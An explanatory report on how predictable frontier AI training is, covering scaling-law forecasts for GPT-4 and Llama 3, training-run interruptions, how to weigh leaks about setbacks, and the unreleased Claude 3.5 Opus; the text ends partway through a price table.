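# How predictable frontier AI development is, and what reported project setbacks show

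## How frontier models are made and what can be forecast about them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest measured capability at its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and a few other companies build these models in projects that last many months and use thousands of specialized chips. Engineers can predict some parts of a project closely before it starts, but other parts regularly surprise them. Companies have missed their own announced release dates and trained models that they never released. Reporters have also published unnamed employees' accounts of training that went badly. In this report, a setback is a delay, disappointing result, cancellation or pause in a model project, whether the company has confirmed it or someone has only reported it. What a setback shows about the company, or about AI progress as a whole, depends on when in the project it happened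 and who described it.

### From small experiments to release

A project begins with small experiments. Engineers train models far smaller than the one they want, change the data or the design, and keep the changes that help. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this work in unusual detail. Beam is the company Reflection's first open-weight model, meaning one that anyone may download. It competes with other open-weight models rather than the strongest models of its time, but the companies that build those seldom publish as much. Reflection's engineers set up a "ladder" of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers a model uses on any one piece of text), compared with 23 billion in the target model. They tried each proposed change on the ladder and asked how much computation the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss, the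 error a model makes when predicting data. If the old recipe needs 110 units of computation where the new one needs 100, the change has a compute efficiency of 1.1. They treated differences under 5 percent as noise.

Results from small models do not always carry over to large ones. A talk at the engineering conference @Scale on OPT-175B, a model that Meta released in 2022, discussed the limits of such transfer. Reflection's engineers dealt with one cause, a difference in how often data is repeated. Their final run would go through its computer code more than twice on average, but a small model trained briefly on the same collection would see almost nothing twice, so a recipe that depends on fresh data would look better than it is. They therefore cut the small models' data in proportion. By the end of this stage, the company knows which ideas worked and has a scaling law, a fitted formula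 that relates loss or another score to model size, data and computation. Outsiders see job advertisements, chip purchases and perhaps a research paper.

The next step is pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training itself, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. It takes place in a training run, which is one continuous effort, lasting weeks or months, to train a model on a computing cluster. Beam's pretraining run took 21.9 days on 6,144 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic, and covered 23.8 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Two engineers were on call at all times, and an alert went out whenever the loss jumped. The company therefore learns of trouble quickly, while an outsider may know that the cluster exists without knowing what the company is training on it. A company may also change its plan during a run.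 *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that while pretraining Llama 3, its flagship of 2024, Meta added non-English text, mathematics and recent web pages and cut back data it had come to consider low quality.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into a usable one. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to do more of whatever scored well. Meta's team did six rounds of post-training, collecting new human judgments for each. Reflection ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs, roughly twice the GPU time of Beam's pretraining. The company says scores on its own tests were still rising with "no sign of a plateau". If so, when to stop was a decision about time and money, not something the engineers could have calculated. Post-training is also when a company first learns what customers will be able to do with the model.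 Outsiders hear about it, if at all, from early testers and leaks.

Safety testing overlaps with post-training. Reflection used its own framework to evaluate Beam's risks in biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offense and loss of control, and rated it "Limited" in all four. Outside firms, including Gray Swan and Irregular, ran further tests for Reflection. On Reflection's own benchmarks, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests tends to make it refuse more harmless ones too, so a team can keep adjusting for a long time. The public normally sees these results on release day or later.

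Executives then decide whether to release the model, under what name and to whom. They have its test scores, the cost of running it and whatever they know of competitors' plans to go on. No scaling law predicts this decision, but outsiders can observe it better than any other step because it adds an entry to the release record, the dated public history of which models came out and how they scored.

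### Four things people forecast

The question "Will the next model live up to expectations?" can refer to any of four quantities, some of which are much more predictable than others.

The loss a model will reach in a planned training run is the easiest thing to forecast. A company can fit a curve to the losses of its small models and extend it to the large one, without using any results from the large run. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 shortly after the run started. Reflection reports that Beam's pretrained model matched its predicted performance. An outsider who lacks the small models' results cannot make this forecast with any precision.

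It is harder to forecast a named model's downstream performance, meaning its scores on tasks people care about rather than its loss. Meta's researchers forecast one such score for Llama 3 in two steps. They first related the amount of computation to the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, then used an S-shaped curve to relate that probability to the share of questions answered correctly. The first step used models trained with at most 10²² arithmetic operations, 3,800 times fewer than the 3.8 × 10²⁵ in the final run. The forecast was only slightly too low, which is impressive, but the example they show is a multiple-choice test, ARC Challenge, and the second step also used the finished Llama 2 models. The method starts from pretraining computation, so it doesn't forecast how much a month of reinforcement learning will improve performance on long programming tasks.

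A release date depends on every stage and on the executives' decision at the end. The computing may be the more predictable part. Beam's pretraining and main reinforcement learning run together took about fifty days, which a planner could have estimated from the number of chips and their speed. It is much harder to predict how many experiments will fail, or whether a company will respond to a competitor's release by waiting and improving its own model.

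The last quantity is the best score that any company will reach by a given date, which no single project determines. If five companies each have an independent 60 percent chance of reaching some level by December, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99 percent. Real companies' chances are not independent, because they buy similar chips and use similar methods, and a common obstacle could stop them all. The main question in judging what a setback means for the whole field is therefore whether it comes from such an obstacle or from one company's own mistakes.

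### Kinds of setback

Setbacks range from trivial problems to ones that end a project, and each kind is relevant to different forecasts. The table lists them in rough order of severity, except for the deliberate pause, which is last because it does not fit on that scale.

| Setback | What happens | Forecast it upsets |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware interruption | A chip, cable or server fails, and the run resumes within minutes or hours | Usually none |
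| Restart from a saved copy | Engineers discard recent training and go back to an earlier state, often with new settings | Release date, by hours or days |
| Disappointing result | The model scores below the company's expectations | Scores of the named model |
| Delay | The company moves its date or lets it pass | Release date |
| Release under a lesser name | The company presents the model as a smaller step than it had planned | Scores of the named model, since the name now belongs to something else |
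| Cancellation | The company never releases the model | Release date and scores together |
| Deliberate pause | The company stops training or holds a model back, for instance to build safeguards | Release date |

After a cancellation, a company can still use the unreleased model for distillation, which means using a larger model's outputs or judgments to train a smaller, cheaper one. A pause, unlike the other entries, may be a sign that a model turned out more capable than the company's safeguards allow for.

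### How routine interruptions are

The mildest setbacks are the best documented. Meta pretrained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on up to about 16,000 GPUs. In one 54-day period, the job stopped 466 times, about once every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned 47 of these stops for maintenance or changes to settings and data. The other 419 were unexpected, and the team attributed about 78 percent of those to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The GPUs work in step, so a single failure may force the whole job to restart. Still, more than 90 percent of the elapsed time went into useful training. Engineers had to intervene significantly by hand only three times, and they never had to recover from a diverging training loss.

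Other papers have repeated the count somewhat inaccurately. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives it as one hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that is the average interval between all 466 stops over the 54 days, including planned ones. Hardware faults alone occurred about once every four hours. Scale explains much of the frequency. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on surviving such interruptions, cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a smaller job on 1,024 GPUs.

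An earlier Meta training run seems to have gone much less smoothly. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes training OPT-175B on 992 GPUs. Over two months, hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team took more than 100 machines out of service. The team estimated that there were also 70 or more automatic restarts. When the loss diverged, or rose when it should have fallen, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. They also tried a different training algorithm, but switched back when progress flattened. The later run used about sixteen times as many chips and needed three major manual interventions.

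Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* explains that the company published the OPT-175B logbook, a day-by-day record by the engineers on duty, so that other researchers could build on the work. A page titled *OPT-175B* on Glenn K. Lockwood's website says the logbook is 114 pages long and estimates that the training job was running only 52 to 59 percent of the time. This estimate is probably too low, because it divides the total computation by 147 trillion operations per second per GPU, the highest speed Zhang and colleagues report, and so counts every hour of slower running as partial downtime.

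The team aimed to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Despite the troubled run, OPT-175B roughly did so on 10 of 16 standard tests when the prompt included no worked examples. If someone had leaked the logbook halfway through the run, its account of broken machines and diverging losses would have been accurate but a poor guide to the outcome.

Not all later projects have run more smoothly than Llama 3. Beam's pretraining needed 103 recoveries in 21.9 days. A typical restart took about an hour, including the slow return to full speed, and 19 times the job crashed again before reaching it. Only 77.0 percent of the elapsed time produced training that Reflection kept, though the cluster was used for other work during some of the rest. By contrast, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, kept one job on 9,600 GPUs productive up to 97 percent of the time over three months. Reflection's engineers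 concluded that the frequency of interruptions depended more on the cluster than on their software.

Engineers often restart training to make changes rather than to recover from a failure. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts for changes to code or data in three months of ByteDance's training jobs, 17.3 percent of all recorded incidents. One job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days, partly because of faults and partly because engineers kept improving it. Over those days, its loss fell and its speed rose.

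### Who reports a setback, and what that can establish

A company statement is good evidence for things the company controls, such as whether it has released a model or moved a date. Its figures may be correct but still flattering. In its introduction to Beam, Reflection reports that 92.3 percent of pretraining time was productive "toward the end", meaning the last fifth of the run, after a batch of repairs. The figure for the whole run, 77.0 percent, appears about eighty pages later. Most announcements don't provide both kinds of figure.

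Securities filings are reports that publicly traded companies must provide to regulators and investors. Companies can face legal penalties for misleading statements in them, so they are strong evidence on spending, contracts and acknowledged risks. But they rarely describe a particular training run, and private companies may file very little.

A named engineer can explain what broke and why, and risks their reputation if the account is wrong. But people see only their own part of a project, and they simplify. Susan Zhang, first author on the OPT paper, said the run took 56 days, but the logbook's dates span 63, and Lockwood's page does not explain the difference. If accounts of a well-documented project can differ by a week, outsiders should not expect a passing remark about a secret project to be precise.

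An anonymous leak establishes only that someone told a reporter something and that the reporter found it credible enough to print. Several independent sources or an internal document make it stronger evidence. The weakest part of a leak is usually an adjective such as "disappointing", which compares a result with an expectation. Readers seldom learn what the expectation was, or whether the source saw the model before or after post-training.

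A company's silence is the weakest evidence of a setback, because companies are usually silent about most projects, including those that go well. It becomes more informative once a promised date has passed.

Two terms help in weighing such reports. A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. News that a run keeps crashing probably has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that the project will fail, since the successful runs kept crashing too. This is uncertain because OPT-175B, Llama 3 and Beam were all released, and no company has published an equally detailed log of a model it abandoned. Cancelled projects may well have had more crashes, or worse ones.

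## How OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance before training it

The small models that a company trains beforehand are a better guide to how good a finished model will be than crashes during its training run, which reveal little. The best-known forecast made from small models is the one for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose the model's size, data or training computation, but it explains how the company forecast GPT-4's loss and its success on part of a programming test.

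OpenAI wanted these forecasts because engineers usually improve a model by training it many times with different settings, which isn't feasible for a run as large as GPT-4's. The company therefore designed its training methods to behave predictably at every size, so that engineers could use small models to learn how the large one would behave.

### Extrapolating the loss

OpenAI used a power law with a constant added:

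L(C) = a·Cᵇ + c

C is the computation used in training, and L(C) is the loss at the end of training. OpenAI estimated a, b and c from the small models. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as computation grows. The constant c is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain even with unlimited computation, because nobody can always guess the next word of a text from the words before it.

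The small models used the same methods as GPT-4 and at most one ten-thousandth of its computation. OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the forecast after the main run had started but used none of the run's results, so it could have made the same forecast beforehand.

To illustrate the extrapolation with invented numbers, suppose a company has trained three small models and measures computation as a fraction of what its planned large model will use.

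| Computation | Loss | Loss above 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000,000 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 1/10,000 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 1/100 (no model trained) | 1.55 (forecast) | 0.15 |
| 1 (the planned model) | 1.475 (forecast) | 0.075 |

The loss falls by 0.6 and then by 0.3, so each hundredfold increase in computation brings half the improvement of the one before. If that continues, all later improvements (0.15, 0.075 and so on) add up to 0.3, and the loss can never fall below 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4, which is the constant c. The part of the loss above 1.4 halves with each hundredfold increase, so two more increases reduce it from 0.3 to 0.075 and bring the total loss to 1.475. In the formula, a is 0.075 and b is about −0.15.

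Leaving out the constant would make the forecast too low. The loss fell by 15 percent between the second and third models, and a company that expected it to keep falling at that rate would forecast 1.7 × 0.85², or about 1.23, which no model of this kind could reach. Small measurement errors also lead to larger errors in the forecast. If the third model's loss had been 1.75 instead of 1.70, perhaps because of badly chosen settings, the same method would have forecast about 1.60, so an error of 0.05 in one measurement would have changed the forecast by almost 0.13. Fitting the curve to more models makes the forecast less sensitive to such errors.

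OpenAI reports that its curve predicted GPT-4's loss "with high accuracy" and shows this in a chart, but it gives no numerical error. The test was still demanding, because the curve had to hold across a factor of 10,000 in compute and OpenAI committed to its prediction before it knew the result.

Other developers cannot assume they will get such a result. The two most influential papers on scaling laws, from 2020 and 2022, contradicted each other on how fast a model's size should grow relative to its training data, and early language models were too large for the data they were trained on. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that the main difficulty is tuning, meaning the search for good settings such as the learning rate. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. With 4 combinations of settings per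 model size, they saw no law. With 64 they saw a rough one, which became accurate only with 256. Small models are more sensitive to settings than large ones. Only 7.9 percent of the settings they tried came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A company that tries too few settings may blame a new design for poor results that bad settings caused.

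### Forecasting success at programming

Loss is hard to translate into anything a customer would notice. OpenAI therefore also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of exercises in which a model writes short Python functions. A model's pass rate on an exercise is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the following relation held approximately, where α and k are positive constants:

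−(average of log pass rate) = α·C⁻ᵏ

The left side is zero for a model that always succeeds and large for one that rarely does. Halving it for a single exercise has the same effect as taking the square root of the pass rate. So if a small model solves an exercise 10 percent of the time, and each increase in computation by some fixed factor halves the left side, the next three pass rates are 32, 56 and 75 percent. (These numbers, too, are invented.)

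OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest exercises and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It recorded its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training and used only information from before the run, including results from models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It shows the results for the third-easiest group and describes those forecasts as very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

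The method only works for skills that small models already have to some degree. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI used only exercises that every small model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. The average of the logarithms also differs from the score people usually quote, which is the ordinary average. If a model solves one exercise 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, its ordinary average is 50 percent, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to 30 percent. OpenAI doesn't claim to have forecast GPT-4's headline score on HumanEval, which was 67.0 percent, up from 48.1 percent for GPT-3.5. The forecasts it describes also don't cover the simulated bar exam, on which GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10 percent of test takers and GPT-4 around the top 10 percent.

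OpenAI also gave an example of a skill that could not be predicted by extrapolation. The Inverse Scaling Prize had collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. On one of these, Hindsight Neglect, GPT-4 reversed the downward trend, so anyone extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a decline instead of an improvement.

### Why a predictable loss does not give predictable skills

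A year before the GPT-4 report, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic described this pattern in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Loss falls smoothly, while particular skills can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of three-digit additions right, while the version with 13 billion got 8 percent right and the version with 175 billion got 80 percent. The researchers compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. Loss is an average over a wide variety of text, and addition is a tiny part of that text.

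Scoring only the final answer can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. If an answer takes ten steps and counts as correct only when every step is right, a model that gets each step right half the time will succeed about 0.1 percent of the time (0.5¹⁰). Its success rate rises to 3 percent when it gets each step right 70 percent of the time, 35 percent at 90 percent, and 74 percent at 97 percent. Finer scoring removes some of this irregularity, but Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite later work in which some of it remained.

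Small models' scores are noisy as well. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which compared models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters, reports that accuracy on a single task varies considerably between saved copies of a model, especially a small one. It found smoother trends in bits per byte, a measure of how much probability the model gives to the right text.

Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty, because forecasting a model's score requires forecasting the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* A model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of the question, and it gets a point if the right answer has the highest probability among the listed answers. Suppose a larger model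 raises the probability of the right answer from 2 to 4 percent but raises that of one wrong answer from 1 to 5 percent. The larger model is better at predicting the right answer, but it loses the point.

Schaeffer and colleagues studied how the scoring method affects predictability in five families of models on twelve tests. On ARC Challenge, a test of school science, they measured how closely each question's score followed the amount of training computation. When the score was the logarithm of the right answer's probability, about 90 percent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. That share dropped to 40 percent when they compared the right answer only with the listed alternatives, and the correlations weakened further when they scored each answer as right or wrong. Much of the noise in single questions may cancel out over a whole test, though. Meta's forecast for Llama 3 on ARC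 Challenge was only slightly too low.

A change of data can make a forecast less reliable even if the scoring stays the same. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. RedPajama seemed to be the better training data for CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, when they measured the loss on C4, but C4 seemed better when they measured the loss on program code. If a company changes its data between the small models and the large one, or during the run, as Meta did with Llama 3, the loss it forecast becomes a weaker guide to the skills it hopes for.

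Loss can track downstream results closely under controlled conditions. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) varied model size and the method of stretching a limited supply of data, and found that downstream results followed a single curve determined by the loss. But for harder tests such as HumanEval, on which the models scored near chance, it measured bits per byte on the correct answer instead of accuracy. This measure is itself a kind of loss, and it doesn't show how soon a model would start to produce working programs.

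Post-training is probably the largest source of uncertainty today. It mattered less for the exams that OpenAI gave GPT-4, where the model did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of mostly open-weight models and found that the effect of post-training depends on the task. Before post-training, models already come close to the best post-trained ones on MMLU-Pro, a test that relies heavily on knowledge, but they fall well short in mathematics and in following instructions. The researchers also estimated that the highest score a model with 13 billion parameters could reach rose from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro and from 3 to 94 percent on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, between the earliest and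 latest dates in their data. Someone who knew a model's size but assumed that post-training would not improve could have underestimated its MATH Level 5 score by about 90 percentage points.

### Forecasting skills directly

Some researchers fit a curve to test scores instead of the loss. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) uses an S-shaped curve that relates accuracy to the logarithm of computation. This shape suits scores that start near chance, climb and level off near the maximum. But the early, flat part of the curve contains little information about when the climb will begin.

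Scores on many tasks do not follow a simple curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalyzed existing results for 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were noisy, or showed no trend. The 39 percent measures how well curves fit existing results, not how well they forecast the results of larger models, although later papers cite it as evidence that most such curves fail to extrapolate. A smooth fit could still fail at a larger scale, and another method might predict a sudden jump. The pattern also depended on the experiment. CommonsenseQA scores went up and down as models improved in one set of results, but followed a clean trend in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices.

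Papers from 2026 offer several ways around these problems. Zhang, Jin and colleagues observe that models with equal pretraining computation can score very differently after post-training. Their method, prescriptive scaling, therefore estimates a ceiling that 98 percent of post-trained models with a given amount of computation should score below, rather than an average score. They fitted the ceiling to models released in one period and tested it on models from the next. The share of new models below the ceiling differed from 98 percent by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a constant ceiling that ignored computation. These errors are in the share of models, so they do not show how accurately the method predicts test scores.

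Four of the six tests had ceilings that stayed fairly stable. The ceiling for mathematics, a kind of reasoning that companies have worked hard to improve, kept rising. The periodic checks also covered only amounts of computation that both periods had in common, so they show how well a ceiling holds as methods change, but not whether it could have been used to forecast a model larger than any before it. The evidence for closed frontier models is even weaker. The same S-shaped curve fits their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, about as well as a more flexible curve does, but this doesn't show that it could have predicted those scores.

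Another approach gets more information from a model that cannot yet solve the task. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) have the model read an expert's solution. At each word, they record how highly the model had ranked the word the expert wrote next and how sure it was. A model may be able to follow much of an argument this way long before it can produce one. They call these scores proxy metrics because the scores stand in for the test. On six hard reasoning tests, a combination of the scores ranked 18 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters in nearly the right order. The rank correlation was 0.81 (where 1 would be a perfect ranking), compared with 0.36 for the loss on ordinary web text. The ranking is useful for choosing between existing models, but it does not predict how high any of them will score.

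Patel and colleagues did forecast actual scores for one model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3-7B. They used results from its first 80,000 training steps to predict its accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. Across ten tests, forecasts from proxy metrics missed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the loss and 5.5 for Owen's type of curve. Proxy metrics gave the best forecast on only five of the tests, and on OpenBookQA they missed by 6.9 points where Owen's curve was almost exactly right. Their average error was lower largely because the other two methods missed by very large margins on tests such as HellaSwag and ARC Challenge. None of the ten was a hard reasoning test. On hard reasoning tests, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the proxy metrics but not the accuracy. The early and final OLMo-3-7B results also came from the same training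 run, so the experiment provides little evidence about predicting a much larger model's scores from those of small models.

The most direct answer to the problem of zero scores is to make the test easier by degrees. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give small models part of a worked solution and measure how their accuracy rises as they see more of it. In its simplest form, their law is

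accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here C is the logarithm of the computation or of the number of parameters, H is the amount of help, and the three β values come from fitting the law to the small models. The function σ produces the S-shape. The law adds the effects of help and scale, so a given amount of help is equivalent to a certain increase in scale. Small models with plenty of help can therefore indicate how a large one will do with none. The forecast uses the large model's C and sets H to zero. The full version of the law adds a floor and a ceiling, which the researchers also estimate.

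They tested the method on Delphi, a series of open models trained in the same way at different sizes. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, they predicted the accuracy of one trained with 10²³ on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The forecast came within 3 points of the true figure, 25.9 percent. An ordinary scaling law gave a forecast that was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when it used models trained with up to 10²² operations. The best Delphi forecast also needed a stronger model that had seen the solutions and influenced the small models' choice of words.

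Across Delphi and the Qwen and Gemma families of open models, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary method. The tests included AIME, a mathematics competition, and part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, so the results are evidence about reasoning. But every model already existed when the researchers made these forecasts, and the Qwen and Gemma families had already gone through post-training. A company planning a new model would have to assume that its future post-training will work about as well as it did for the small models.

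### What a company knows before, during and after a run

Before a run starts, a company with carefully tuned small models can forecast the loss and make good choices between training recipes. Choosing between recipes is easier than forecasting a score because many errors affect both options alike. Patel and colleagues used models with as few as 4 million parameters to compare 25 collections of training data for a model with 1 billion. They picked the better collection in more than 85 percent of pairs, using about one hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to train the larger model. The company can probably also estimate the average score on a familiar test if its small models already do better than chance. For hard reasoning tasks, published results suggest that forecasts for open models are typically off by several percentage points. Frontier companies may have better unpublished methods,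 but outsiders cannot check.

Once a training run is under way, its early results predict some later results better than others. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 public training runs, showed language models and conventional forecasting programs the first 20 percent of each, and asked them to predict the rest. They scored the forecasts on a scale where 0 is no better than repeating the last value and 1 is perfect. For loss curves from pretraining and from fine-tuning, a form of post-training on example answers, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program 0.62. For reward curves from reinforcement learning, which track how well the model does on its training tasks, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13. No method reliably identified the runs that would later fail. If the same is true inside the large companies, an employee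 who sees a poor early curve may not know whether the project is in trouble, and neither will a reporter the employee tells.

The company can learn other things, including how much post-training adds, only once the model exists. It has to test the finished model for skills that the small models lacked entirely, and it will find only what someone thinks to try. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a video game whose makers had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. With the right inputs, players got the model to discuss any topic they liked.

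## Claude 3.5 Opus, announced and never released

A company learns much of what matters about a model only after training it, so a promise to release one is a forecast. Anthropic sold its Claude models in three sizes: Haiku (small and cheap), Sonnet (mid-sized) and Opus (large and expensive). It released all three sizes of Claude 3 in March 2024, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet on June 20. In the announcement, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Anthropic said it would release Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Opus "later this year". It released Haiku that autumn but never released Claude 3.5 Opus.

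### From the promise to Claude Opus 4

In *Wayback Machine* (2024), the independent AI researcher Simon Willison used the Internet Archive's saved copies of Anthropic's list of models to show that it still had Claude 3.5 Opus as "Later this year" on October 8, 2024, but did not mention the model on October 22. Anthropic launched an upgraded 3.5 Sonnet and announced 3.5 Haiku that day. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), its announcement, did not mention Opus either. Willison guessed that the company had cancelled the model or delayed it indefinitely. Anthropic did not remove the promise of 3.5 Opus from its June announcement.

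In November, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had run into difficulties developing the model, in an article NDTV carried as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*. It cited two people familiar with the matter. One of them said that Anthropic had trained 3.5 Opus and found that it beat the older Opus on evaluations, but by less than it should have, given its size and the cost of building and running it. The claim that the model disappointed comes from that one anonymous person, and Bloomberg printed no scores.

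Beating the older Opus was also a low bar, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already done it in June. In Anthropic's own coding evaluation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64 percent of the problems and Claude 3 Opus solved 38 percent. Bloomberg did not report how much better 3.5 Opus was than 3.5 Sonnet, which a customer choosing between the two new models would have wanted to know.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that removing the wording was a marketing decision to show only "available and benchmarked models". That explanation doesn't quite fit the list Willison saw on October 22, which still included 3.5 Haiku as a future model, though Anthropic had published benchmark scores for Haiku by then.

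For the release date, the spokesperson pointed to an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the Lex Fridman Podcast. In the podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he declines to give a date but says that, "as far as we know", Anthropic still plans to release a Claude 3.5 Opus. He plays down the wait by saying that only three months had passed since the first 3.5 Sonnet, though it was at least four. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* treated the interview as confirmation of a delay, from "this year" to "at some point".

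Claude Opus 4, the next Opus model to be released after Claude 3 Opus, came out fourteen months later, on May 22, 2025. *Claude 4*, Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, does not mention 3.5 Opus. Outsiders therefore don't know whether Opus 4 was a new model or was developed from the promised 3.5 Opus.

### SemiAnalysis's account and Amodei's denial

On December 11, 2024, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) offered a more favorable explanation in *Scaling Laws*. They wrote that Anthropic had finished training 3.5 Opus and that it "performed well, with it scaling appropriately". In their account, Anthropic kept the model in-house and used it to improve the new 3.5 Sonnet, the October version, through synthetic data (training examples written by a model) and reward modeling (using a model's judgments of answers to guide reinforcement learning). Sonnet got much better but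 cost about as much to run as before, so, they wrote, it made no economic sense to sell the larger model as well.

This account comes from SemiAnalysis, a paid newsletter and research firm that covers chips and the AI industry. SemiAnalysis cites no source for it, even an anonymous one, and gives no scores. Its writers may have good contacts at Anthropic, but readers can't tell whether the claim came from an engineer, a document or the writers' own inference. The claim also supports the article's main argument, a long attack on the view, common in late 2024, that scaling had stalled.

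Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed any of this, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to have denied part of it. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that Anthropic had not used "a larger or more expensive model" in any way to train 3.5 Sonnet, "contrary to some rumors". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* read this as a denial that Anthropic had used synthetic data from Opus 3.5.

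The denial may not cover the October upgrade. Amodei says Sonnet was trained nine to twelve months earlier (roughly February to April 2024) and came out 15 months after GPT-4 (June 2024). Both dates fit the first 3.5 Sonnet and not the version SemiAnalysis had written about, which presumably was trained further later in the year. But he says in the same passage that Sonnet "remains notably ahead" of DeepSeek's new model, and the Sonnet on sale that January was the upgraded one. He was probably denying the whole rumor, but his wording doesn't rule out that Anthropic used a larger model for the upgrade alone.

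The reports from Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis conflict less than they seem to, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee pointed out in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. In both, Anthropic trained the model and then held it back, and they differ only about the reason. A third explanation, that the model worked but cost too much to serve, is already part of the other two. Bloomberg's source found the result disappointing given the model's size and cost, and SemiAnalysis gave cost as the reason for not selling it. "Scaling appropriately" might also mean only that the model's loss matched the predicted curve. As GPT-4's forecasts showed, a company can predict the loss well without knowing how useful the model will be, so one employee could call the run a success while another called the model a letdown.

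### The economics of distillation

Distillation is common enough that the SemiAnalysis account is plausible on its face. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes frontier companies as "routinely" distilling their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. In December 2024 Anthropic was offering distillation as a service through Amazon, which it announced in *Claude 3.5 Haiku on AWS Trainium2 and model distillation in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). Willison noted that customers could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet to train the smaller Claude 3 Haiku in a preview of that service.

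The process starts with a large model that the company has already paid to train. Engineers have it write several solutions to each of a set of tasks, such as programming exercises. They run the solutions, throw away those that fail and train the small model on the rest. When a computer can't check answers by running them, the large model can judge them and provide the scores for the small model's reinforcement learning. Patel and colleagues point out that a better judge produces better training data, which is a reason to build a large model even if no customer uses it.

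All of this is a one-time cost, but a model on sale also costs money each time someone uses it. Anthropic does not publish what its models cost to run, so the table uses list prices instead. It applies them to a hypothetical request in which a programmer sends 10,000 tokens of code and gets 2,000 tokens back. Willison (2024) listed the first three prices in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* in June 2024, and Anthropic set the last, for 3.5 Haiku, that December.

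| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | Price of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | $15 | $75 | 30 cents |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | $5 | $15 | 8 cents |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3 | $15 | 6 cents |
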